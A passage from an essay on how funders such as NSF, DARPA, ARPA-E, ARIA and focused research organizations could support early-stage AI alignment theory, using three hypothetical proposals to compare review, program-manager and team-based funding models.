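NSF has recently given its officers more power in ordinary review too. It cut the minimum number of reviews to two in policy notice NSF 26-200, which took effect on December 8, 2025. The notice also raised the limit on an EAGER grant from $300,000 to $400,000 and on a RAPID grant from $200,000 to $300,000.

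A staff memo from the week before matters more to A's chances. In it, NSF (2025) announced that officers could recommend an award based on individual reviews, without a panel discussion. Officers could already decline low-scoring proposals that way, and the agency now strongly encouraged them to do so. Panelists could no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the officer had set aside. When a panel does meet, its summary should usually be no longer than five sentences, including a note of any significant disagreement.

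Officials did this to save labor after a 43-day government shutdown and deep staff cuts, when they had a year's budget to commit by September 30, 2026. They did not present it as a way to fund bolder research. They wrote that program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without the usual three or more reviews, and that outside review would remain a hallmark of the process.

This could help or hurt A. An officer who likes the proposal can fund it after two sympathetic reviews without risking a hostile panel, but an officer who dislikes it can decline it after two poor scores, before any panelist who understood it could insist on a discussion. Monmouth University warns its applicants that fewer reviewers will mean more emphasis on clarity and fit with a program, and less on speculative potential. Hurried officers also have less time for the long conversations with applicants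 that Wagner and Alexander thought had produced the most fruitful SGER projects.

In the September 2026 memo that promised golden tickets, Stone said that NSF was building on EAGER and RAPID to expand its short-duration grants, with applications of only a few pages and quick decisions. He reasoned that researchers can often find out quickly and cheaply whether an exploratory idea has promise. This seems true of A, since a competent theorist could probably discover within months that a definition of goals also applies to things that have none, such as bricks.

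### When discretion becomes political control

Program officers' discretion helps A only if the people who use it are judging the research. Since President Trump signed an executive order on grantmaking in August 2025, the debate has been more about which officials should overrule reviewers than about whether officials should do so at all.

On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to turn much of the order into regulation. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), senior appointees at more than 40 agencies would review discretionary awards before they went out, and each award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026) reports that agencies could also end active grants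 at any time based on their priorities.

The stated aims of OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) are transparency, accountability and oversight, so that agencies don't waste or misuse public money. There is a respectable argument for these aims, since taxpayers pay for the research, nobody elected the program officers, and governments have always decided how much to spend on cancer research and telescopes.

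But an appointee who signs off on individual awards can choose which cancer researcher has the better plan while claiming only to decide that the country needs more cancer research. Critics have reason to expect this. Quinn (2026), in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More*, reports that the administration has canceled grants over ideological objections and funded topics of its own choosing, such as an alleged connection between gender dysphoria and violence. University and science experts told McLean (2026), in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*, that the rule would undercut peer review. The public had submitted nearly 500,000 comments by late July, according to Song (2026), in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*.

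In June, before OMB had finalized its rule, NSF released a draft of its new grants guide that would have had senior leaders review funding recommendations. The draft would also have let the agency end a grant because of "changes in priorities" (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). NSF received more than 3,200 comments, many urging it to wait. In November, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that the agency had removed the provisions tied to OMB's rule and would reconsider them once OMB issued a final version. Congress had meanwhile barred OMB from taking the rule further before December 11.

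NSF's retreat is limited. It did not affect the executive order, and a passage on conference grants in the December 2025 staff memo already mentions that NSF's chief science officer must sign off on award recommendations to keep them in line with the order.

Exploratory grants are more exposed to this kind of pressure than ordinary ones. An appointee who wants to block a reviewed proposal has to overrule several experts who praised it in writing. These outside reviewers may be conservative, but one official can't easily pressure them. An EAGER grant is supported only by the recommendation of a program officer, who works for the agency. An appointee could also exploit this weakness to fund a favorite idea that no panel would accept. The cap on each grant limits the damage from any one such award, but not from a long series of them.

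### Proposals A and C ask for an EAGER grant

B is ruled out at the start because NSF does not allow officers to use EAGER for work that its other programs could fund. With its benchmark and promised result, B is an obvious candidate for an ordinary grant.

A's author writes to an officer who handles AI research and asks to talk. The lack of an accepted method hurt A before the panel, but it is now part of A's case, because EAGER is meant for early work on untested ideas. C's author can make the same argument. But the officer can ask follow-up questions, which is difficult with a written proposal. If the officer asks, "What would make you give up on this definition?", A's author has an answer, but C's author will have to improvise, which an officer who knows the subject may notice.

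An officer who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell an A from a C, and one who belongs to a rival school may reject an A in five minutes. If a single officer decides for the invented agency, and judges as well as the reviewers in the champion example, the agency funds two As and about one C. If every applicant can try three officers in different divisions and needs only one yes, the odds are the same as under the champion rule. If the conversation also makes officers half as likely to approve a C, the agency would fund five As and only about one C. But officers who are worse at telling As from Cs could fund more Cs than As, as reviewers could under the champion rule.

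An agency that wants to fund alignment theory this way has to take the most care over whom it hires. It needs officers who have read widely enough in the field to question an applicant, and preferably several who disagree with one another. They also need time to talk and a budget they control. DARPA, the US defense research agency, goes further and lets a program manager design a research program around a question.

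Even a good officer can only fund the start of A. SGER grants were not renewable, so a researcher who wanted to continue had to submit an ordinary proposal to an ordinary panel. Of the SGER holders known to have done so, 73 percent had won a grant by the time of the survey, and only 18 percent had lost. But most of them had data that a panel already knew how to evaluate. A's author would return with a definition that excludes bricks and perhaps a prediction that someone could test on small models, and the panel would again have to tell A apart from C, whose author would have three papers and a workshop.

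## The DARPA program manager

A program manager at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, starts with a technical question, decides what would count as an answer, and looks for teams to find it. A program officer with EAGER money has to wait for somebody like A's author to get in touch. The US government has copied DARPA's arrangement for energy research (ARPA-E) and intelligence (IARPA). Britain's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has tried it on AI safety.

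### How a program starts and ends

The steps are easiest to follow at ARPA-E, which let Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, study its internal records. A program there goes roughly like this:

1. The agency hires a scientist or engineer for about three years, with no prospect of a career there.
2. The new manager writes a technical thesis, an argument that some specific capability is within reach and would matter a great deal. One early program asked for electric-car batteries that held more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour. A typical system then cost $800 to $1,200.
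3. The agency's leaders question the manager and approve the program or send it back.
4. The agency publishes an open call. Applicants send a short concept paper, and some get encouragement to write a full proposal. Outside experts score the full proposals, and applicants can answer the criticisms.
5. The manager picks several teams that will approach the target in different ways. The battery program divided $35 million among ten teams, whose ideas included new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. The agency's director makes the formal decision but nearly always agrees with the manager.
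6. The manager and each team negotiate a budget and milestones, the results on which further money depends.
7. The manager can later extend a project, shrink it or end it.

DARPA's own managers have even more freedom at the fourth step, since they can choose proposals without asking outside reviewers. An NSF program officer's job differs at nearly every point.

| | DARPA-style program manager | NSF program officer |
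|---|---|---|
| Term | A few years | Often permanent, though NSF also borrows academics for a few years |
| Research question | The manager writes it | Applicants mostly bring their own |
| Approval | Leaders approve a whole program before proposals arrive | A division director approves each award after review |
| Call | A specific target | Usually a broad subject area |
| Selection | The manager builds a set of teams and may overrule reviewers | The officer recommends awards, normally guided by reviews |
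| Progress | Milestones and frequent contact | Annual reports |
| Stopping | The manager can end a project that isn't progressing | The officer seldom intervenes |

Managers' short terms are supposed to make them bolder, because they have no long career to protect with safe choices. Managers also see every proposal in a program, while half of ARPA-E's reviewers read six or fewer. A manager can therefore fund two rival schools of thought on purpose and compare what they produce.

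The drawback for A is at the second step. If an NSF panel rejects a proposal, the applicant can revise it and try again. But if no DARPA manager is interested in the question of what a goal is, A's author has no funding call to answer.

### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to assess every proposed program. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them. Suppose a manager wants to build a program around A's question, with A's author leading one of the teams. The answers might go as follows:

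1. *What are you trying to do, without any jargon?* Find a way to tell whether a trained AI system is pursuing something or only repeating habits that worked in training.
2. *How do people do it now, and what are the limits?* They look for a scoring rule that the system's behavior maximizes, but such a rule exists even for a brick.
3. *What is new, and why should it succeed?* The scoring rule must be much simpler than a full description of the behavior. That ought to exclude bricks, though it might exclude some real goals too.
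4. *Who cares?* People who test AI systems before release would know which ones might keep working toward an end in unfamiliar surroundings.
5. *What are the risks?* Every version may still include the brick, or may imply nothing about behavior.
6. *What will it cost?* Mostly salaries.
7. *How long will it take?* Perhaps three years.
8. *What are the mid-term and final "exams"?*

A does quite well up to the eighth question. C may fail the first, because "a unifying framework for goals, agency and abstraction" may contain no objective once the author removes the jargon.

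Answering the eighth question requires the measure that A lacks. The battery manager can weigh a battery, discharge it and check its cost. NSF makes a similar request for "a mechanism to assess success", but an applicant answers it once, on paper, and will probably keep the grant whatever happens. Under a DARPA manager, a team that fails its mid-term exam can lose the rest of its money.

### Can a manager write an exam for theory?

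A manager could start with cases on which the rival schools agree. For example, a brick has no goals, and a program that reaches the same square of a maze from any starting point has one, at least in whatever sense each school allows. The manager would collect a few dozen such cases, leaving out disputed ones such as thermostats, and keep some secret so that no team could tailor its definition to them. For the mid-term exam, each team would apply its definition to the secret cases.

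The manager could create a benchmark for A by basing the final exam on the prediction that A's author might have offered an NSF panel. A separate team would train small models, and the theorists would predict which ones will keep steering toward the same outcome in new surroundings. To pass, predictions based on a definition would have to be more accurate than those from a crude rule, such as picking the models that scored highest in training.

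The value of such an exam depends on how well it separates As from Cs. Suppose the invented agency's panel has funded three As and four Cs, as before, with two-year grants that all cost the same each year. If 90 percent of As and 25 percent of Cs pass an exam after the first year, the agency continues 2.7 As and one C on average. About 73 percent of its second-year spending on these projects then goes to As, up from 43 percent, and it has saved enough to start three new projects. If the exam consists of counting papers, all seven teams will probably pass, and the agency will gain nothing from being able to stop them.

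A harsh exam would also stop good work. Theorists can spend a year on definitions that fail and find the right one the next year. If only half the good projects passed, the agency would still spend a larger share of its second-year money on good projects than it would without an exam, but it would have ended the other half early.

The choice of exam also favors some theorists over others. Altair does not think current models show the phenomenon he wants to study, so he could reasonably refuse to have his theory judged on small ones. Ngo's objection also applies, since a really new concept may solve problems that nobody thought to put in the exam.

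Teams working on the same question, with the same cases and the same test, have much of what Kuhn thought a paradigm supplies. A program manager can create these conditions for a few years by paying for them, without waiting for the field to agree. If the manager picks the wrong question, several teams will work on it at once. An agency could limit this risk by hiring two managers from different schools of thought and giving each a smaller budget.

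### What ARPA-E's managers chose

Managers who can overrule reviewers may never do so. ARPA-E is a good place to check whether they do, because it collects outside reviews but lets managers depart from them. Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 full proposals to its targeted programs from 2009 to 2015. The proposals averaged three reviews each, and the agency selected 31 percent of them.

Of 165 funded projects that had ended by 2015, 55 percent would not have been funded if the agency had simply ranked each program's proposals by average score. If managers had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69 percent, so they evidently paid some attention to reviewers. An extra point of average score on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

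Managers also tended to favor proposals on which reviewers disagreed. Among proposals in the same program with the same average score, a one-point increase in the standard deviation of reviewers' scores raised the chance of selection by about 14 percentage points. This effect is weaker when proposals with only one or two reviews are excluded. A more robust finding is that a high top score helped a proposal, while a low bottom score did it little harm. Managers chose somewhat as if each proposal needed one reviewer to champion it, although they had not been told to apply that rule.

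Two smaller findings bear on A. Once a proposal had reached this stage, reviewers' scores for the applicant's qualifications had little or no relation to selection, while scores for scientific merit and impact did. This favors applicants in a young field who have a short record. And if one reviewer in three called something about a proposal "creative", its chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher than that of proposals with the same average score. But Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so one of them could stand out by luck, and reviewers might also call C creative.

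The projects that a ranking would have rejected did about as well as the others. Across the whole sample, 45 percent of projects produced at least one publication, 42 percent a patent application, and 32 percent some sign of commercial progress, such as private investment. Projects with low average scores did not differ significantly on any of these measures, though projects with a very critical reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The estimates are imprecise enough that the study might not have detected a difference even if low-scoring projects were 20 percentage points less likely to produce a publication.

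The managers may have spotted what reviewers missed, or the scores may have been poor predictors, as they were among the best-rated grants at NIH. If the scores were poor predictors, a manager could have picked low-scoring projects at random and done no worse. Goldstein and Kearney could not separate these explanations because they had no results for the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down. Managers also supervised the projects they had chosen, and may have given extra help to the ones they had defended against reviewers. And six years is a short time to judge energy technology.

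A more serious difference from alignment theory is that a manager who wrongly backs a battery will find out when somebody tests it. ARPA-E's data show that managers will use their discretion when the agency encourages them to, but not how well they would use it in a field where the results are as hard to judge as the proposals.

### Changing and ending projects

Managers can also revise their funding decisions after a project starts. Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold ’em* (2020) reports that ARPA-E staff can abandon, shrink or expand projects, options that staff at most public funders rarely use. A manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*.

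The averages suggest that managers added more time and money to projects than they cut. In the 2024 study, the average project was planned for 2.2 years and $2.14 million, and ended after 2.7 years and $2.38 million. No project was planned to run much beyond three years, but the longest lasted five. The sample excludes projects still running at the end of 2015, so it probably understates the extensions. There may also have been many cuts that the averages don't show, and a threat to end a project may change what a team does even if the manager never carries it out.

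For A, an extension may matter more than the threat. A program manager who has followed the project for two years can extend it, whereas after an EAGER grant, A's author would have had to go back to an ordinary panel.

### Which problems suit the model

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that the DARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology near the start of its S-curve, in a field where ideas have trouble getting from researchers to users. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort people have put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits.

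The DARPA model fits alignment theory in most respects. The field has a practical mission, there is no ready market for a definition of goals, and the work seems to be at an early stage. But placing the field on an S-curve requires a measure of performance. Battery researchers can use watt-hours per kilogram, whereas alignment theorists would first have to agree on a measure. They would have the same problem answering Heilmeier's eighth question, which is how to check a project's success midway and at the end.

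Skeptics also doubt that the model works as well as its reputation suggests. Its admirers cite the internet and the Global Positioning System, and *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds an early DARPA effort on mRNA vaccines. These examples are among the best results from sixty years, and a list selected that way can make any funder look successful. DARPA also has an unusual advantage because the US military can buy what the agency's teams invent. The same article says that governments have struggled to set up new agencies of this kind.

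A few enormous successes can make up for many failures, so a long list of failed programs would prove little. But this doesn't tell us whether DARPA's successes needed DARPA. ARPA-E offers better evidence, because researchers have studied its projects as a group and it has no military customer. Goldstein and Kearney cite work that found startups with ARPA-E money were more innovative than other clean-technology startups, although they may still have struggled to attract investors. So program managers seem able to choose research well without a military customer, but the lack of one seems to make it harder to find someone to pay for the product.

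A's users would be other theorists and the people who test AI systems. They could use a good definition for free, so A needs no investors, but the manager will also never learn from buyers whether the definition was worth having.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is the closest thing to a trial of the program manager model in AI alignment. Its first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, published his thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), in February 2024. It begins with the limits of testing. Evaluators can try only a finite number of questions on an AI system, and if they find no problem, they have learned little about the questions they didn't try.

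He proposed to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. For an electricity grid, for example, AI systems would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification. The specification might cap the probability that the AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Another AI system would then search for a proof that the controller stays under the cap. A simple program, which people had verified separately, would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the system that found it. If the proof failed, a more cautious backup controller could take over.

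The program has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple divided it into three areas: the mathematics and software for writing models and checking proofs, the machine learning to use them, and applications in fields such as energy and clinical trials. Each had its own form of evaluation. The application teams would write benchmarks for the machine-learning team, users would review the interfaces, and the software developers would have to meet requirements drawn up with the theorists.

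Dalrymple, who wanted mathematical guarantees for AI systems, had no such test for the theorists. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by "subjective review". He also expected them to change problems every quarter, or even every month, as they learned more.

Adoption is a better test here than in an open field, because the program's developers had to turn the theory into software. C's author could impress a panel with a unifying framework, but would struggle to tell a programmer what to build. But everybody in the program is working within Dalrymple's approach, so adoption shows that an idea is useful for gatekeepers and leaves open whether gatekeepers are a good approach.

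Proposal A would probably not have fitted the program. A gatekeeper has to prove what a controller will do to the grid, and the proof is the same whether or not the controller has a goal. Dalrymple invited theorists to suggest related problems, but those problems would have had to arise from the gatekeeper work. Proposal A could therefore be excluded without any reviewer finding fault with it.

### The program changes course

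The largest award was to be £18 million for the machine-learning area. In its call for the first phase, ARIA (2025) asked for teams that would found or host a nonprofit. It would judge them on their ability to advance the research and on their plans for governance and security. ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the second phase, which only one could win. The winner was to propose its own milestones, agree on them with the program's staff, and report every quarter.

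ARIA did not choose a winner. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon exist anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call, and they stopped the competition.

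In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced him as director. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* published in May, Ammann moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and wrote that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million.

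An NSF panel could hardly have reacted so fast. Dalrymple's forecast also looks accurate a year later, at least for mathematics, since general-purpose models now find difficult proofs that a computer can check. But the speed hurt the teams that had spent months preparing for a competition with no winner, and applicants who see this may be more hesitant to enter the next one.

The new projects have much clearer tests than the theorists' work did. In its current call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA asks teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and each finished system is tested by whether a separate "red team" can break into it. Ammann expects the applications to have the program's most measurable effects while it is running.

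Wentworth might see this as another case of people moving to easier problems. The stated reasons, however, were faster AI progress and the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and ARIA left the theorists' contracts and aims unchanged. Still, the change is a warning for anyone who wants a program manager to protect theory, because the freedom that lets a manager start a program on an unfashionable question also lets that manager, or the next one, turn it toward something easier to test.

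### Doubts about the guarantees

Critics had questioned the whole approach, which its supporters call guaranteed safe AI, before ARIA changed it. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that people should be extremely skeptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proof only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough. He would rather people spent that time studying the threats directly.

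Ammann answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written before she became director. She argues that an inexact model can support a guarantee if the limits it sets are correct. For example, if a machine is safe at every temperature below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on a model that correctly shows the temperature will stay below 50, even if it doesn't predict the exact figure.

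This works for temperature because engineers know what to measure and roughly how it behaves. One commenter asked how anyone would write such a model of human psychology, which a system would need if its specification forbade manipulating people. A loose enough model would be true, but it might rule out almost everything useful the system could do. Ammann's answer seems adequate for grids and software, but much less so for a system that talks to people.

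Another commenter accused supporters of switching between the two cases, using well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees are feasible and AI in general to argue that they are necessary. The commenter called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the main paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was already funding projects that would test the idea.

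The cybersecurity projects may provide a demonstration, as an earlier DARPA program did. A decade ago, HACMS, under Kathleen Fisher, produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive. But the commenter who wanted a demonstration had said in the same discussion that better software security would be great and was "not really an AI safety agenda". Others disagreed, partly because secure computers would make it harder to steal a dangerous model. If all eight projects succeed, they will show that AI can make proving things about software much less work, but nobody will have had to write a model of a person to show it.

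## Focused research organizations and NSF's X-Labs

DARPA and ARIA mostly fund teams at existing universities and companies. A focused research organization (FRO) is a new nonprofit whose full-time staff build one tool, dataset or method, after which the organization closes or changes form. In 2026 NSF began funding similar organizations through its X-Labs program.

### What an FRO is for

Some scientific projects are too big for one academic lab and not profitable soon enough for a company. According to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, the idea of the focused research organization (FRO) came out of talks about this problem among researchers mostly trying to map the brain. Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs in four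 years for about $1 billion. They blamed this problem on incentives. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages systematic teamwork, while companies reward teamwork but have little reason to make things everybody can use for free.

Under their plan, a project would have to:

1. need more coordinated engineering than a university can provide;
2. benefit society broadly, in ways that industry can't quickly turn into profit;
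3. offer a chance to speed up a whole field with new technology;
4. have a clear goal, with numbers to reach or a concrete design to build.

Each FRO would get $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. A chief executive would run it, the core staff would have no other job, and the government would renew it only in exceptional cases. If the team discovered something outside its mission, it would pass the discovery to other researchers and carry on. Rodriques and Marblestone suggested that a program manager choose the projects, as at DARPA, because a committee of peer reviewers might avoid projects of disputed feasibility.

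### How Convergent Research chooses projects

In 2021, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts FROs. It has since raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, according to its *Get involved* page. Its FROs are a little smaller than the memo proposed. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick describe teams of 10 to 30 people with budgets of $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years.

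Convergent's staff look for missing capabilities that hold back many researchers at once, and think there may be 100 to 200 of these across the sciences. To find them, they question scientists, hold workshops and hire fellows to study a field. They learned that scientists seldom plan projects on this scale without a credible prospect of funding, because they have experiments to do and papers to write. Convergent then asks how the results would reach users, and drops any project that a university, company or government lab could do.

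In Britain, Convergent and ARIA held an open call and received nearly 100 applications. Five founding teams, one of them working on hardware for governing AI, entered a six-month residency, where they had to turn their ideas into detailed technical plans and present them to a panel of funders. Manchester Times' *Convergent Research and ARIA Launch Two New UK Focused Research Organizations* reports that the residency led to two FROs, Echo Labs and Meridial, and that Meridial is building microscopes to track connections between brain cells in living animals.

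Proposal A would probably fail Convergent's last test, because a theorist can work on a definition of goals at a university. Proposal B would probably fail too, because one lab can try to lower a sycophancy score. Proposal C's author could get further than either by proposing a large "platform for agency" with twenty staff.

### The Lean FRO

Although much of mathematics requires only pen and paper, Marblestone and Gamick had a hunch that better infrastructure would help, because so many sciences depend on mathematics. Early in their search they settled on Lean, an existing language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. The mathematics FRO's job was to develop Lean so that many more people could use it.

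Their original reason was that mathematicians could build on one another's proofs without having to trust them. Lean then became important for AI, because when a machine produces proofs faster than anybody can read them, software has to check them. Marblestone and Gamick also expect Lean to help people prove that software is secure, which ARIA's cybersecurity teams are now trying to do.

The Lean FRO could begin with a clear engineering task, even though nobody knew which theorems its users would prove or that some of those users would be AI systems. The FRO's contribution to Lean's success is harder to judge, because mathematicians had begun to adopt Lean before the FRO existed, and AI companies would have wanted a proof checker anyway.

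The result is easier to measure at the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, another of Convergent's FROs. It works on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, where researchers want to analyze many samples at once. Its team described methods that raise the number of samples in a single run nearly 30-fold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), which argues for X-Labs, credits FROs with cutting the cost of proteomics 27-fold, a kind of figure that any laboratory can check against its own spending.

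Convergent does not seem to spend unusually large sums on each FRO. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Convergent once received $50 million in philanthropic commitments to launch two FROs, an average of $25 million each, which is near the bottom of the range in the 2020 memo.

Even with targets this clear, the founders had trouble with milestones. They first copied DARPA and wrote specific numbers into their plans years in advance, but found that they could not forecast the right numbers and that teams learned most from things that went wrong. Convergent now asks each FRO for a fixed long-term aim, which it calls a North Star, and lets the team revise its near-term goals several times a year. It also sets go/no-go points, at which a team tests the premise of the project and may abandon the work.

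### How NSF's X-Labs work

NSF launched X-Labs in May 2026 with $1.5 billion for the next decade. In the solicitation, NSF asks for full-time teams to build "platform technologies", tools that others can build whole fields or industries on. Its examples include the internet and PCR, the standard method for copying DNA.

A team passes through several phases:

1. Phase 0 lasts about nine months to a year and pays up to $1.5 million. The team refines its idea and plans its organization.
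2. NSF then decides whether to continue. It expects to make these decisions for the first topic from June 2027.
3. Phase 1 lasts two to three years and pays up to $50 million a year.
4. Successful teams can enter Phase 2, whose length varies, and in some cases a Phase 3.

Spread evenly over ten years, the $1.5 billion budget is $150 million a year, which would pay for only three labs at the maximum of $50 million a year each. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* puts the lower end of Phase 1 at $10 million a year, which would allow fifteen labs.

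An X-Lab must control its own money, hiring, research direction and intellectual property. A university can host a team during Phase 0, but by Phase 1 the team must be able to spend its budget without the university's approval. NSF first called these conditions an "autonomy factor test" and later softened them to an "assessment" without bright-line rules.

Applicants first submit an eight-page proposal. NSF gives roughly equal weight to the team and to the clarity and ambition of its mission, then invites the best applicants to present their plans. Outside experts and federal staff comment separately and don't have to agree as a panel. An NSF team then ranks the applicants, and a contracting official selects among them, considering the balance of the whole group.

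In December 2026 NSF announced that it intended to select seven teams for Phase 0 in the first topic, scientific instruments. One team comes from Convergent and aims to map individual protein and sugar molecules inside tissue. Another comes from MIT, so it will have to show NSF that it can operate independently.

None of the five topics for 2026 and 2027 covers AI alignment. NSF lists them as instruments for sensing and imaging, connections between quantum systems, superintelligence for physical systems, the design of proteins and genomes, and computation at the limit of physics. Superintelligence for physical systems is the closest, but it is not about making AI do what its designers intend. NSF asked the public in September to suggest further topics, so somebody could still propose alignment.

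### Betting on a team

In *A New Model for Science Funding*, Ruiz (2026) interviewed Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the NSF directorate responsible for X-Labs, and Adam Russell, who runs the program. Russell said he had wondered while at earlier agencies why funders couldn't "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". Gianchandani said Congress wanted his directorate to try new ways of supporting research.

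Russell's main argument is that a funder that optimizes assumes it knows exactly what it wants to build, which can make its choices fragile. He wants NSF to fund research in more varied ways, much as biology copes with a complex world by trying many things. He doesn't expect X-Labs to look like existing laboratories, which is one reason teams get an early phase to work out their own form. They also have to make some technical progress in those months. The standard they have to meet is to "take us from disbelief to doubt," a phrase he borrowed from DARPA.

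That sounds promising for A, whose author also doesn't know exactly what to build. But the variety Russell describes is mostly between organizations, and NSF still wants each one to have a defined mission. It excludes work on several branches of a technology "without a clear and defined Mission", and the main milestones in Phase 1 must be quantitative, with verifiable exit criteria.

NSF pays for each milestone only after the team completes it. Teams also get regular payments for quarterly reports, but NSF does not intend these to cover all the salaries of a larger lab, and the technical milestones are meant to pay substantially more. NSF lets teams renegotiate milestones and expects even good teams to miss some of the riskiest ones. Still, a team that spent two years working out what its target should be would struggle to pay its staff.

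NSF's leadership seems to intend this division of labor. In the September memo, Stone recommended milestone-based funding when "an ambitious objective can be clearly specified", and short grants for exploratory work. By that standard, A fits EAGER better than milestone-based funding.

### What could alignment researchers specify?

The main argument against funding an FRO before a field has a paradigm is that an FRO needs a deliverable, and A's author is still working out what to deliver. If a funder insists on a deliverable, the author has to choose a definition early, and twenty people may spend five years building on it. The argument is strong for A but doesn't apply equally to all alignment work.

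| Work | Could an FRO specify it now? | How a funder would check it, or why it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Test models with planted faults | Yes | Count the models and confirm that each has its fault |
| Tools for finding such faults | Yes | Measure success on models the team has not seen |
| A shared library of computer-checked proofs about agents | Partly | Lean can check the proofs, but people must choose the definitions |
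| Small models for testing predictions about goals | Partly | The team can build the models, but theorists may dispute what they show |
| A definition of a goal | No | The schools disagree about what it should include |
| Deciding what results on weak models imply about stronger ones | No | Nobody can safely find the answer by releasing a dangerous system |

Building the test models and tools would be close to the work existing FROs do. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with planted faults. An FRO could make thousands, vary the faults systematically, and maintain the collection as AI systems change. This work is dull and earns academics little credit. The project would suit Convergent better than NSF. Rodriques and Marblestone count a dataset as a proper output for an FRO, but X-Labs must produce more than papers and datasets, and NSF won't accept a proposal whose main product is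 a testbed.

A proof library for alignment is a less certain case for an FRO than Lean's example suggests. Mathematicians can share a library because they already agree on basic definitions, such as what a prime number is. Lean can't determine which definition of a goal is better, and would accept one under which a brick has goals. An alignment library could hold rival definitions, with proofs of which ones imply which others. That would be useful to A's author, and an FRO could specify the library without deciding which definition was right.

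Choosing a definition too soon can be expensive. As an invented example, suppose a $30 million FRO builds software around one definition of a goal, and the definition has a one in five chance of being useful. On average, the funder spends $150 million for each useful result. Now suppose the funder first makes ten exploratory grants at the EAGER limit of $400,000, for $4 million in all, and these raise the chance to one in two. The average cost falls to $68 million. The grants would pay for themselves even if they raised the chance only from 20 to 23 percent, because they cost so little compared with the FRO.

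A large team could also distort a small field. An FRO of twenty people would be at least twice as large as any theory agenda for which Arb Research had staffing estimates. Young theorists looking for a job would have a reason to adopt its definition.

Some theorists would object to settling definitions first and building afterward. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit whose leaders come from cryptography and other fields. They want to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition. They expect to work on both at once, as cryptographers do, because researchers may discover which concept a definition needed while building a protocol, or may have to restate the problem after proving a goal impossible.

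That is a good reason for A's author to build things while working on the definition, but a weaker reason to hire twenty engineers, since a few people can design and analyze a protocol on paper. It also shows why milestones fit such work badly. A team could miss its second-year milestone because it proved that the original problem was the wrong one, even if that proof was the year's most valuable result.

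### Letting the team look for its own target

Supporters of independent labs reply that funders should fund the organization and let it choose its projects. Reinhardt (2022), in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, argues that NSF and NIH rely on grants tied to milestones, which give researchers little reason to take risks, and proposes a portfolio of independent research organizations instead. The Institute for Progress's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* similarly argues that teams applying AI to science need room to change course because the best direction is often unknown at the start.

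Convergent's experience with milestones gives this reply some support, because its founders ended up allowing far more freedom than they had planned. Resolution, a large alignment nonprofit, already has a portfolio of research directions instead of a single deliverable. A team like that could drop a definition after six months and move its people to another without writing a new proposal.

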